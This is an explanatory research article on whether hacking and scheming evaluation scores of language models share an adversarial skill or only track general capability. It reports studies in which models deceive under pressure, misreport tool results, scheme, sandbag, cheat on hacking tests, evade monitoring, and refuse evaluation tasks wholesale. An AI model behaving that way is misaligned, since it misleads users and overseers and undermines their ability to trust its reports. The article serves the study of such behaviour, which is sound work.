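# Separating adversarial skill from general capability in correlations between hacking and scheming evaluations

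## What hacking and scheming evaluations measure, and what a general capability factor is

Developers and government institutes test large language models for abilities that could do harm. Hacking evaluations measure whether a model can find or exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Scheming evaluations measure a model's ability or tendency to pursue hidden aims by deceiving the people who develop or use it. Models that score well on hacking also tend to score well on tests of the skills that scheming needs. One possible reason is that both draw on a common skill at outwitting an opponent. Another is that strong models are good at nearly everything. The difference matters because, if the common skill exists, training a model for security work might also make it better at deceiving people.

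### A typical hacking evaluation

Hacking evaluations usually consist of capture-the-flag challenges, which AI testers borrowed from human security competitions. The model has to find a weakness in a target system, break in and retrieve a secret string, called the flag, so scoring needs no human judgement. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a suite of these tasks, covering web attacks, cryptography, reverse engineering and other areas. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives results on 70 of them: 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 suit apprentices, 19 suit practitioners, and 8 suit experts with ten or more years in the field. Each model had five attempts per task, and its score was the average success rate.

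AISI also runs longer exercises called cyber ranges, in which a model attacks a simulated network from first access to full control. One of them, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. The score is the number of steps the model completes.

Most hacking benchmarks test how well a model exploits weaknesses more than how well it finds them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of Anthropic's Mythos models by a research group that tracks AI progress, drew on about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits. CyberGym, for example, supplies a description of a historical vulnerability and asks for code that triggers a crash. Hacking benchmarks also usually lack an opponent. AISI's ranges have no active defenders and no penalty for setting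 off alerts, so a model can complete the whole attack without hiding anything.

### Scheming evaluations

Tests of deception skill give the model a reason to mislead someone and score whether it picks a move that would work. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments by Thilo Hagendorff in which GPT-4 could carry out deception strategies, while an older GPT-3 model failed even in simple scenarios. However, the experimenter supplied the aim. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that such results show an ability growing from one model generation to the next, but are not evidence that a deceptive aim arose within the model.

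Other tests count how often a model deceives when nobody has told it to. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave nine frontier models 1,532 pairs of professional tasks. One version of each pair was neutral, and the other added pressure, a reward, weak checking or conflicting goals. The score was the share of tasks in which the model misrepresented the facts, for instance by reporting a successful download after the tool had returned an error. GPT 5.6-Sol did so in 2.2% of the neutral tool-use tasks and 36.8% of the altered ones. Such a rate measures propensity (what a model tends to do unprompted) rather than capability (what it can do when it tries). *PropensityBench* (2025) found that propensity was largely independent of general capability.

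A model that meant to deceive its testers would also have to know when it was being tested. Evaluations of situational awareness measure what a model can work out about itself and its circumstances. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) shows models transcripts and asks whether each one comes from an evaluation or from real use. It scores each model by the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen one from real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and the twelve models in the study scored above 0.75. This score covers only part of awareness. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, found that how well a model detects tests and how much its behavior changes in them can diverge substantially.

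Strategic underperformance, or sandbagging, is the deliberate lowering of one's own score. Testers compare a model's normal results with its results when it has a reason to do badly, as *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) does. Doing badly on purpose can take skill. Random guessing on a test with four options per question scores about 25%, so a model that scores 5% must know most of the right answers in order to avoid them. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) applied this logic to small models and found that, when told to underperform, they shifted towards certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers.

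### How a general capability factor appears in a table of scores

Suppose five models take four benchmarks. The numbers below are invented, and each is a percentage of tasks solved. The deception column measures skill, meaning how often a model succeeds in misleading another player when a game's rules call for it.

| Model | Science | Coding | Hacking | Deception | Average standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
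| A | 50 | 20 | 10 | 30 | −1.24 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 20 | 40 | −0.71 |
| C | 60 | 35 | 40 | 50 | 0.00 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 30 | 70 | 0.71 |
| E | 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 1.24 |

The variance of a column is the average squared difference between its scores and their mean. The hacking scores have a mean of 30, so the differences for A to E are −20, −10, 10, 0 and 20, and the variance is 200. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 14. The deception scores have a mean of 50 and also a variance of 200.

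A model-level correlation uses one pair of scores per model. For hacking and deception, we multiply each model's two distances from the mean, average the five products (which gives 140), and divide by the product of the two standard deviations (200). The result is 0.70, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no linear relation. Every other pair of columns in the table correlates at 0.7 or 0.8. Science and deception correlate at 0.8 despite having no obvious connection.

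A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain why columns move together like this. A simple way to approximate one is to standardise each column, by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, and then apply principal-component analysis. Standardising gives each of the four columns a variance of 1, so the total is 4. Principal-component analysis finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most across models, with the squared weights adding up to 1. Here the weights are almost equal, at 0.51 for science and deception and 0.49 for coding and hacking. This sum has a variance of 3.25, which is 81% of the total. Because the weights are so similar, the plain average in the last column of the table ranks the models in the same order.

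A benchmark's loading is how strongly it reflects the factor, and in this simple case it equals the correlation between the benchmark and the weighted sum. Science and deception each have a loading of 0.92, and coding and hacking each have a loading of 0.89. Researchers call a dimension a general capability factor when it accounts for most of the differences between models and every benchmark loads on it strongly and positively.

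Real leaderboards look much like the invented one. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation (a correlation between orderings instead of raw scores) of 0.73 among its benchmarks. For benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding, the median was still 0.68. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) found that the first component explained 79.4% of the variance in a snapshot of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. The share depends on which models and tests are included. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, whereas Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reported about half for a much more varied collection. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40–60%.

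A benchmark labeled as a safety test can still largely measure general capability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the first principal component of scores on ordinary benchmarks as a capability score and found that many safety benchmarks correlated highly with it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, which tests how well models meet human preferences. A deception test could easily correlate highly with capability too.

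None of this shows that there is a single mechanism inside the models. Epoch AI's essay on the subject contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on everything, with a "contingent" world, where developers work separately on many unrelated abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both. The general factor describes how scores vary across models, and it is safest not to infer anything more from it.

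### The adversarial-reasoning hypothesis

Hacking and scheming may draw on a shared skill beyond general capability because they require similar things. A hacker has to anticipate what a defender has guarded and what they have overlooked, and a schemer has to do the same with an overseer. Both search for flaws in a system that someone else believes to be sound, and both do better if nobody notices. *Understanding Large Language Models* supports the point about anticipating others by citing an old argument from developmental psychology that, to deceive on purpose, an agent must make another's false belief a sub-goal of its plan.

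The hypothesis is that a distinct skill, the adversarial-reasoning factor, helps with both. In symbols, let G be a model's general capability and A its adversarial-reasoning skill, with A defined so that it is uncorrelated with G:

hacking score = a₁G + b₁A + u₁

deception score = a₂G + b₂A + u₂

The a's and b's are loadings, and each u combines measurement error with whatever is specific to that test, such as knowing how a web server works. Under the hypothesis, b₁ and b₂ are both greater than zero, and A contributes little to ordinary tests like the science questions, since otherwise there would be no reason to call it adversarial. Under the rival view, at least one of the b's is zero, and the two scores are correlated only because both depend on G.

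Teachers of computer security call a similar skill in people adversarial thinking, which the textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* defines as the combination of hackers' technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning. The technological capabilities have no evident use in lying to an overseer. If anything carries over from hacking to scheming, it should be the strategic reasoning, which the textbook links to anticipating defences and not getting caught. Existing hacking evaluations require rather little of this reasoning. A model has no one to outwit on a cyber range without defenders, and it can exploit a buffer overflow without manipulating anyone's beliefs. So b₁ might be close to zero on today's benchmarks even if the skill exists.

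Anthropic's account of its own model also favours the simpler view. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company did not explicitly train the model to hack, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This developer's account does not test the hypothesis, because broad training could have raised A along with everything else.

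### Prediction and explanation

People who ask whether hacking scores "go with" scheming skill may be asking a predictive question or an explanatory one. The predictive question is whether a hacking score forecasts scheming-relevant capability. Any correlation is enough for that, whatever its cause, as long as new models keep following the general trend. The explanatory question is whether hacking and scheming share a specific skill, and only the correlation that remains after controlling for general capability can answer it.

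The invented table gives a clear yes to the first question and nothing at all for the second. Take the average of each model's standardised science and coding scores as its general capability. Then subtract from the hacking and deception scores whatever that average predicts. The leftovers are called residuals, and the correlation between them is a partial correlation. It comes to −0.02, down from 0.70. Model C hacks better than its other scores suggest and Model D deceives better than its other scores suggest, but the two surpluses do not go together. (With five real models, of course, no partial correlation would be worth much.)

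Zhu found something similar in real data, using benchmarks of paid professional work instead of deception. Under a rule fixed before the analysis, those benchmarks did not form a factor of their own. The professional-work scores could still be predicted well from the other benchmarks in the set, whose simple average accounted for 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, but the three factors did worse than the average under a different class of statistical learner.

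The answers to the two questions differ most clearly when someone trains a model specifically on security. The straight line that best predicts deception from hacking in the table is 50 + 0.7 × (hacking score − 30). If a company trained Model C on security tasks until its hacking score rose from 40 to 60, with science and coding unchanged, the line would forecast a deception score of 71. If the two benchmarks share only general capability, the true score would stay at 50, and the forecast would be 21 points too high. If the training also strengthened a shared adversarial skill, the deception score should rise too. A flat deception score would still not rule out a shared skill, because the training might have taught facts about software flaws without exercising that skill.

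*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of roughly this kind, which Cisco built from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with extra training on security material. On a test of matching known vulnerabilities to their underlying type of weakness, it scored 75.3%, against 53.1% for Meta's own 8B chat model and 68.4% for a Llama model about nine times its size. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, it scored 68.3%, slightly below the 8B chat model's 69.8% and far below the larger model's 85.7%. These tests measure security knowledge and analysis, not the ability to break into systems. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) comes closer to the imagined case, because it describes models trained on 486 records of successful capture-the-flag attempts. Showing whether such training affects deception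 would require deception scores from before and after it, which Yang and colleagues did not report.

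## Why the two scores correlate even without a shared adversarial skill

Under the rival view, hacking and scheming scores correlate only because both depend on general capability. If that is right, we can calculate how strongly the two scores should correlate with each other from how strongly each correlates with general capability.

### The product rule

Standardise general capability G and both scores, like the columns of the invented table. Without a shared adversarial skill, the equations from the previous section reduce to

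hacking score = a₁G + u₁

deception score = a₂G + u₂

On this scale a₁ is the correlation between hacking and general capability, and a₂ is the correlation between deception and general capability. To get the correlation between the two scores, we multiply them together for each model and average over models. The product has four terms:

a₁a₂G² + a₁Gu₂ + a₂Gu₁ + u₁u₂

The average of G² is G's variance, which is 1. The other three terms average zero, because each u is unrelated to G and to the other u. That leaves a₁a₂, so the correlation between the two scores is the product of their correlations with general capability.

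Suppose hacking scores correlate with general capability at 0.85 and deception scores at 0.75. If nothing else links the two scores, they should correlate with each other at 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.64. If a tester observes 0.70 instead, general capability accounts for all but 0.06 of the correlation. With 30 models, the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.85, so the gap could easily be chance. A correlation of 0.70 is therefore not good evidence by itself that the two tests share anything beyond general capability.

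Measurement error could also account for the gap. A model's general capability score is an estimate of G, and noise in that estimate weakens its correlations with other scores. If the score's reliability is 0.9 (90% of its variance is not measurement error), we correct for the noise by dividing the product by 0.9. This raises the prediction from 0.64 to 0.71, slightly above the correlation the tester observed.

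None of this rules out an adversarial skill. A shared skill adds b₁b₂ to the predicted correlation, so loadings of 0.25 on both tests would produce a gap of 0.06, and the skill would account for about 6% of the variance in each score. But anything else the two tests share would have the same effect. For instance, both scores might depend on how well a model keeps track of a long task, beyond what the general capability score captures.

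The invented table in the previous section follows the rule closely. Hacking correlates at about 0.81 with the average of science and coding, and deception at about 0.87. The product of these is within 0.01 of the 0.70 correlation between hacking and deception, which is why almost no correlation remained after controlling for general capability.

### Pooling model generations

A typical comparison includes models released over several years, and this alone can produce a high correlation. Suppose that on both tests, the average scores of generations have a standard deviation of 20 points, and individual models vary around their generation's average with a standard deviation of 10 points. The variances are 400 and 100, so 80% of the total variance lies between generations.

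Suppose also that the generation averages on the two tests are perfectly correlated, while within any one generation the two scores correlate at only 0.1. The generation averages then contribute 400 to the covariance between the scores, and the differences within generations contribute 0.1 × 100 = 10. Dividing 410 by the total variance of 500 gives a pooled correlation of 0.82.

A tester who pools the generations therefore sees a correlation of 0.82, even though knowing which of this year's models hacks best would barely help in guessing which deceives best. The pooled figure also depends very little on the correlation within each generation. If that correlation were −0.5, so that better hackers were clearly worse deceivers, the pooled correlation would still be 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.70. If it were 0.5, the pooled correlation would be 0.90.

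Assuming that the generation averages correlate perfectly is generous, but a weaker assumption doesn't change the pooled correlation much. If they correlated at 0.9, it would be 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74.

The effect of pooling is mostly another case of the product rule, with the generation average in place of G. Each score correlates with its generation's average at the square root of 0.8, or 0.89, and 0.89 × 0.89 is about 0.80. Adding the two effects together would therefore be a mistake. If newer generations score higher because they are more generally capable, pooling is one way general capability produces the correlation.

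### Training compute and release date

Model generations differ for many reasons, but training compute and release date are two that are easy to measure. Models with more training compute or later release dates tend to score higher on nearly every evaluation.

The best figures on training compute come from *Safetywashing*. Ren and colleagues used published estimates where these existed, and otherwise multiplied a model's parameters by its training tokens and by six. Among models without chat training, compute had a rank correlation of 0.965 with the paper's general capability score. Among the 21 chat models with a compute estimate, compute correlated at 0.86 with knowledge of cybersecurity. When correlations with compute are this high, any two tests that larger training runs improve will be correlated across models.

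Release date has a similar effect. On Epoch AI's combined index of hacking benchmarks, the scores of leading models had risen roughly linearly since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend. Measures related to scheming can rise over the same months. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring* summarises results from Concordia AI's tracking platform, covering models from 15 developers up to the third quarter of 2025. Over a year, the highest risk index on record rose by 31% for cyber offence and by 50% for loss of control. Two series that both rise over time will be correlated whatever causes each rise, so their correlation is weak evidence of a connection between them.

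Compute probably affects both scores mainly by raising general capability. If so, controlling for general capability removes most of its effect on the correlation. The effect of release date is harder to remove. In the same year, a developer might add security exercises to its training because some customers want help with code, and negotiation games because others want agents that can bargain. Hacking and deception scores would then both rise by more than general capability predicts. The remaining correlation would look like evidence of a shared adversarial skill, even if the two kinds of training had nothing in common except the year they began.

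### Correlations among ordinary benchmarks

Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks that had not been picked for a special connection. It kept only benchmarks for which every pair had at least five models in common, sorted them by hand into maths, coding, reasoning and other, and calculated a rank correlation for every pair. It used ranks because benchmark scores level off near the maximum, so the relation between two benchmarks is often curved.

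The web page with these results gives 17 benchmarks in its summary but 15 in its analysis, and the analysis swaps the median correlations for benchmarks in the same category and in different categories. Epoch AI's newsletter on the same results gives 15 benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. These medians also fit the summary's statement that correlations are nearly as high across categories as within them.

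The gap between 0.79 and 0.68 is small. Two maths benchmarks test much of the same specific knowledge, yet they correlate only slightly more strongly than a maths benchmark and a coding benchmark do. A correlation of about 0.7 between hacking and deception would therefore be ordinary for two benchmarks from different categories.

Epoch AI also correlated each benchmark with the Epoch Capabilities Index, its own general capability score. The median was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. By the product rule, two benchmarks at that median should correlate at 0.81 through general capability alone, which is more than the 0.73 observed. (The comparison is rough, because the index is calculated from these same benchmarks, and this inflates their correlations with it.)

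The 0.73 calls for caution, partly because some pairs are based on only a few models. If two evaluations ranked five models at random, their rank correlation would be 0.7 or higher about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs varies less by chance, but a single entry in the matrix may mean very little.

Pooling models released over many years can raise the correlation between two benchmarks, as Epoch AI warns about its own data. Its scores for METR Time Horizons, which estimates how long a task a model can complete, run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would put those two models in the same order. Fiction.liveBench, a test of understanding long stories, covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ much more from those of other benchmarks. Epoch AI's newsletter suggests that the date range helps explain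 why METR Time Horizons correlates so well with FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, even though current models rank differently on the two.

According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the general index draws on almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and researchers had to add 34 of them to build a separate hacking index. Because the general index includes so little hacking, any correlation between it and hacking scores is not simply a result of overlapping content. The hacking index is less suitable for studying long-term trends. Epoch AI scales it to rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the fact that the two have risen together over the years is not evidence that they are related.

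### Cybersecurity knowledge and jailbreak resistance in *Safetywashing*

*Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) is the earliest of these sources to quantify the link between security and general capability. Its capability score is the first principal component of results on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and it captured 70.8% of the variance across 26 chat models. Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, reversing the sign where necessary so that a higher safety score always meant a safer model.

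The reversal makes one of their most relevant results easy to misread. For cybersecurity, they used part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help an attacker. Because they counted more knowledge as less safe, they reported the correlation with capability as −86.0%. The correlation between capability and the knowledge itself is therefore +0.86, meaning that more capable models knew more about attacking computers. This is stronger than the average correlation of 0.675 among the capability benchmarks themselves.

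In the same paper, scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids repeating common misconceptions, correlated at 0.81 with capability. If only capability links cybersecurity knowledge to TruthfulQA scores, the two should correlate at 0.86 × 0.81 = 0.70. This is the same correlation as in the example above, but TruthfulQA rewards accurate answers, so the correlation would be a poor reason to conclude that hacking and truthfulness draw on a common skill.

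The results were quite different for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Ren and colleagues measured the share of attacks that failed, which had a correlation with capability of −0.31 for jailbreaks written by people, −0.43 for those another model wrote and refined, and −0.28 for those found by an automated search for effective strings of characters. More capable models were slightly easier to break, but capability explained little of the variation. Resistance probably depends more on how each developer trained its models to refuse.

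By contrast, an older adversarial test, ANLI, correlated with capability at 0.82. It consists of language questions that people wrote to fool the best models of the time. The word "adversarial" describes ANLI and jailbreaks equally well, so it doesn't indicate whether a score will follow general capability. *Safetywashing* repeatedly makes the point that verbal arguments about what a benchmark measures are a poor substitute for calculating the correlation.

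The figures are now mainly of historical interest. The models ranged from a Qwen chat model with half a billion parameters to Mixtral 8x22B, more than two hundred times larger, and a range that wide raises correlations for the reasons given above. WMDP also tests only knowledge about hacking. A model can know what a buffer overflow is and still be unable to exploit one, so the 0.86 figure may not hold for capture-the-flag challenges or cyber ranges.

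### The lack of direct evidence

Searches up to December 2026 found no study that directly correlates hacking scores with scheming scores across many models, though one may exist. For now, the claim that the two correlate is an inference from the pattern among other benchmarks, and the 0.70 in the example above is only an illustration.

The nearest available evidence is a set of tests whose results could be used to correlate hacking scores with scheming scores. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 recent models on 29 tasks. Three of the tasks cover hacking: security knowledge, capture-the-flag-style challenges, and writing exploits that a grader then runs. Others cover deception, sandbagging and situational awareness. However, the paper reports correlations for a single loss-of-control score, calculated by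 multiplying scores for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and evasion of monitoring. This score correlated at 0.84 with how often the models did something dangerous without being caught in simulated scenarios.

Correlating the hacking and deception scores of those 13 models would be a useful start, but it would provide only weak evidence. For example, an observed correlation of 0.70 would have a 95% confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.90. One small model, Qwen3-14B, also did far worse than the rest at hacking and autonomous tasks, and a single outlier can strongly affect a correlation across so few models.

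The inference from other benchmarks seems fairly safe for hacking. Hacking tasks consist largely of coding and reasoning, cybersecurity knowledge correlated at 0.86 with capability in *Safetywashing*, and hacking scores have since risen along with other benchmark scores. The inference is much less certain for scheming, because some related tests do not follow the general pattern. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* compared six ways of measuring whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and only 1 of the 15 pairwise correlations was statistically significant across 37 models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) found a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks for AI agents across 18 models.

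Persuasion is perhaps the skill most closely related to deception, and the results there are also mixed. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) ranked 15 models by several methods of testing persuasion. The eight methods that gave reliable rankings had an average correlation with one another of only 0.252, which fell to 0.152 after removing general capability. So capability accounted for part of the agreement, but the agreement was weak to begin with. Correlations between the individual methods and capability ranged from −0.57 to 0.90.

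The product rule gives very different results across that range. The table below assumes that hacking correlates at 0.85 with general capability and that nothing else links it to the other measure. The last row uses the correlation of 0.10 between general capability and safe behaviour in *PropensityBench*, with the sign reversed so that a higher score means more unsafe behaviour.

| Measure | Source | Correlation with general capability | Predicted correlation with hacking |
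|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion on matters of opinion | *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Persuading another party to pay (MakeMePay) | *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* | −0.04 | −0.03 |
| Persuading someone of a false claim | *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* | −0.57 | −0.48 |
| Tendency to behave unsafely | *PropensityBench* | −0.10 | −0.09 |

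The predictions are approximate, since the two sources use different capability scores and different kinds of correlation. But they show that the expected correlation between hacking and "scheming" can be strongly positive, strongly negative or close to zero, depending on which test is used to measure scheming. More capable models scored lower on arguing for false claims because they declined the task more often, so the negative figure for that test does not mean that they are bad at it.

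Studies disagree on whether more capable models misbehave more often. Apollo Research's *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) found that more capable models schemed at higher rates, though with large differences between tasks. In UK AISI's hacking evaluations, every model tried to cheat at least some of the time, but the rate showed no clear trend with capability. In *DECEPEVAL*, stronger models generally deceived less under pressure when using tools, but showed a weak tendency to deceive more when coding. Claude models also deceived more than GPT models of similar coding ability, a difference that a general capability score cannot explain.

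## Choosing scores that measure skill and not willingness

The adversarial-reasoning hypothesis is about skill, so both scores in the analysis need to measure skill, but many published scores don't. A scheming evaluation may measure whether a model can deceive, whether it chooses to, or both. Hacking scores have a similar problem because some models refuse to hack.

### How a mixed score hides or invents a correlation

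Suppose a test records only whether a model successfully deceived someone. A model passes if it is both able and willing:

| | Willing | Unwilling |
|---|---|---|
| Able | Pass | Fail |
| Unable | Fail | Fail |

A failed deception test doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill or the willingness, and this can hide a real connection between hacking and the ability to deceive. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 models are strong at hacking and 20 are weak. Sixteen of the strong models and four of the weak ones are able to deceive, which gives a correlation of 0.6 between hacking and the ability to deceive. If developers have trained the strongest models to refuse, 12 of those 16 might decline the test while all four able weak models attempt it. Four models in each group would then pass, and the correlation between hacking and test results would be zero.

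A mixed score can also create a correlation between unrelated abilities. Suppose that of 40 models, ten can both hack and deceive, ten can only hack, ten can only deceive and ten can do neither. Half the models in each group come from cautious developers and refuse both kinds of task, so these 20 fail both tests. Of the other 20, five pass both tests, five pass only hacking, five pass only deception and five pass neither. The correlation between the test results across all 40 models is 0.33, entirely because of refusals. Controlling for general capability would not remove it, because refusal here is unrelated to capability. An analyst could easily mistake it for an adversarial-reasoning factor.

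Willingness also fits badly into the equations from the first section, which assume that more of a skill always means a higher score. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) points out that a propensity can be too high or too low for good performance. Even ordinary benchmarks may partly measure propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) found that a model's tendency to answer questions beyond its knowledge affected performance on tests such as TimeQA, where half the questions have no answer in the passage.

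### Separating "can" from "does" in deception tests

One way to separate skill from willingness is to run the same scenarios with and without instructions to scheme. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 scenarios in which an agent has an ordinary task and tools it could misuse. With no hidden goal, pressure or hints, the models schemed in 22–32% of scenarios. When the instructions supplied a goal and detailed hints, o4-mini reached 96% and o1 reached 98%. Qwen3-8B reached 99% with only a light hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed at 69% even with detailed hints.

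Claude 3.7 Sonnet is unlikely to be worse at deceiving than Qwen3-8B, a small model that is weaker on most general benchmarks. Ruan and colleagues attribute Claude's lower rate to its alignment or behavioural constraints, so their capability score still partly measures willingness. The scoring is also uncertain. Against human labels, the automated judge had an accuracy and a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%, which is only possible if it marked every transcript in the sample as scheming. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the judge recognises honest behaviour.

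*PropensityBench* is meant to measure willingness alone. Each scenario gives the model a safe tool and a harmful one, both described as able to complete the task. The safe tool keeps returning errors while the pressure on the model rises. Harmful tool use ranged from 10.5% of scenarios for o3 to 79.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When *PropensityBench* gave the harmful tools innocent-sounding names but left their functions and the warnings about them unchanged, o4-mini's rate rose from 15.8% to 59.3%. Renaming a tool can't make a model more skilled, so this score should not be used as a measure of skill in the analysis.

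Lack of skill can also look like deception. In *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models on logic puzzles that gave them no reason to deceive. Given a list of which invented people can contact one another, the model must say whether a message could get from one person to another. Puzzles with more people are harder. The behaviour score is the probability that a model gets a hard puzzle wrong but a simpler version right in the same conversation. Wu, Du and colleagues take the simpler answer to show what the model believes. For most models this score rose with difficulty, and larger models did not always have lower scores.

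A model that solves 95% of the simple puzzles and guesses on the hard ones would get a behaviour score of about 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.48 without deceiving anyone. A weaker model that guesses on both would get 0.25, and a model strong enough to solve both would get 0. The score can therefore rise and then fall as capability increases. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add an intention score, which measures whether a model's accuracy differs between puzzles where the right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no". Random guessing favours neither answer, so they count only high values on both scores as strong evidence of deception. But a model that solves the simple puzzles and makes a fixed assumption about the hard ones could also score high on both, which makes the scores a poor choice for a study of deception skill.

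### Deception rates in *DECEPEVAL*

*DECEPEVAL* (October 2026) has the most detailed results on how deception varies with capability among recent models. Its task pairs cover 28 professional fields, with 550 pairs on tool use, 432 on coding and 550 on long tasks with several stages. The two versions of a task have the same facts, tools and budgets but differ in the inducement to deceive. Xu and colleagues made sure that the agent could access the relevant facts, so that ignorance would not explain a false report. They used Claude Fable 5 to label the results, and its labels agreed with the combined human judgement in 97% of a sample of 100.

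The table gives the percentage of tasks in which each model deceived, first in the neutral version and then with an inducement.

| Model | Tool use | Coding | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 19 → 78 | 7 → 44 | 51 → 99 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 24 → 81 | 4 → 22 | 22 → 99 |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 5 → 46 | 11 → 27 | 6 → 85 |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 2 → 37 | 2 → 32 | 2 → 48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 → 67 | 13 → 28 | 55 → 97 |
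| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11 → 36 | 22 → 68 | 53 → 79 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9 → 36 | 20 → 64 | 58 → 83 |
| Grok 4.5 | 6 → 55 | 5 → 40 | 3 → 100 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 5 → 27 | 2 → 11 | 33 → 94 |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with scores on an outside capability benchmark for each type of task. As mentioned earlier, the rates fell as capability rose in tool use, but increased weakly with capability in coding. In the long tasks, five of the nine models deceived at least 94% of the time with an inducement, which left little variation for capability to explain.

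The developer also seems to matter. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 differ in capability but have nearly the same deception rates throughout. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT 5.6-Sol have similar capability scores for long tasks, but when given an inducement, one deceived in 94% of those tasks and the other in 48%.

Across the nine models, the induced rates for tool use and coding have a correlation of about −0.17, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. Averaging the rates into a single deception score would therefore make little sense.

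Refusals also affect deception rates. When Xu and colleagues increased the number of inducements in each tool-use task from one to four, Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and its refusal rate rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Excluding refused runs, deception fell less, from 77% to 45%.

*DECEPEVAL* measures propensity, so its rates do not belong in the deception-skill column, though they could be useful in a separate column for willingness. Mixing the columns would be risky because skill and willingness can correlate with capability in opposite directions. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, for example, capability correlated at 0.60 with completing tasks but at −0.44 with safe behaviour in tests of misalignment.

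### Attack success plotted against general capability

For hacking, the 2025 edition of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, plots a "safety score" against capability for 18 models in 21 configurations, with some models tested both with and without extended reasoning. The score is 1 minus the share of the 40 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench that the model solved. The points slope downwards, which shows only that more capable models solve more challenges, though the report describes the slope as a trade-off between capability and safety. A model that would never attack a real system gets the same safety score as an equally skilled model that would.

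Half of the capability score on the horizontal axis comes from tests of cybersecurity and IT operations knowledge. Controlling for this score would therefore remove some hacking-specific ability along with general capability, and might hide a real adversarial skill.

Using only an ordinary benchmark avoids this. In the report's published scores, Cybench results correlate at 0.85 with GPQA Diamond, which tests graduate-level science questions. This is good evidence that hacking scores follow general capability, although the 21 data points are not fully independent because some models appear twice. The 2026 update of *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* also describes the correlation between general reasoning and success on Cybench as strong.

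### Refusals in hacking tests

Since then, refusals have become a serious problem for hacking scores. Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026), in *Beyond Success Rate*, ran each model three times on 39 Cybench challenges, making 117 runs. Claude Fable 5 refused every one and scored 0%, though it earned 88% of the points on a test of investigating attacks. The three GPT 5.6 models took the test again after OpenAI had verified the testers' account:

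| Model | Refused runs, first test | Score, first test | Score after verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6-Luna | 10 of 117 | 79.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT 5.6-Terra | 39 of 117 | 65.8% | 85.5% |
| GPT 5.6-Sol | 106 of 117 | 9.4% | 87.2% |

The ranking reversed completely. Kassianik and colleagues caution that the comparison was not controlled, since the date and the provider's systems may also have changed.

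Four of their models also appear in *DECEPEVAL*, so we can see how such a change affects a correlation. With the first set of Cybench scores, hacking and induced deception in tool use correlate at 0.57 across GPT 5.6-Sol, GPT 5.6-Terra and the two DeepSeek models. Substituting the later scores for the two GPT models changes the correlation to −0.61. Four models are far too few to support a conclusion in either direction, but the example shows that refusals can change the sign of the correlation.

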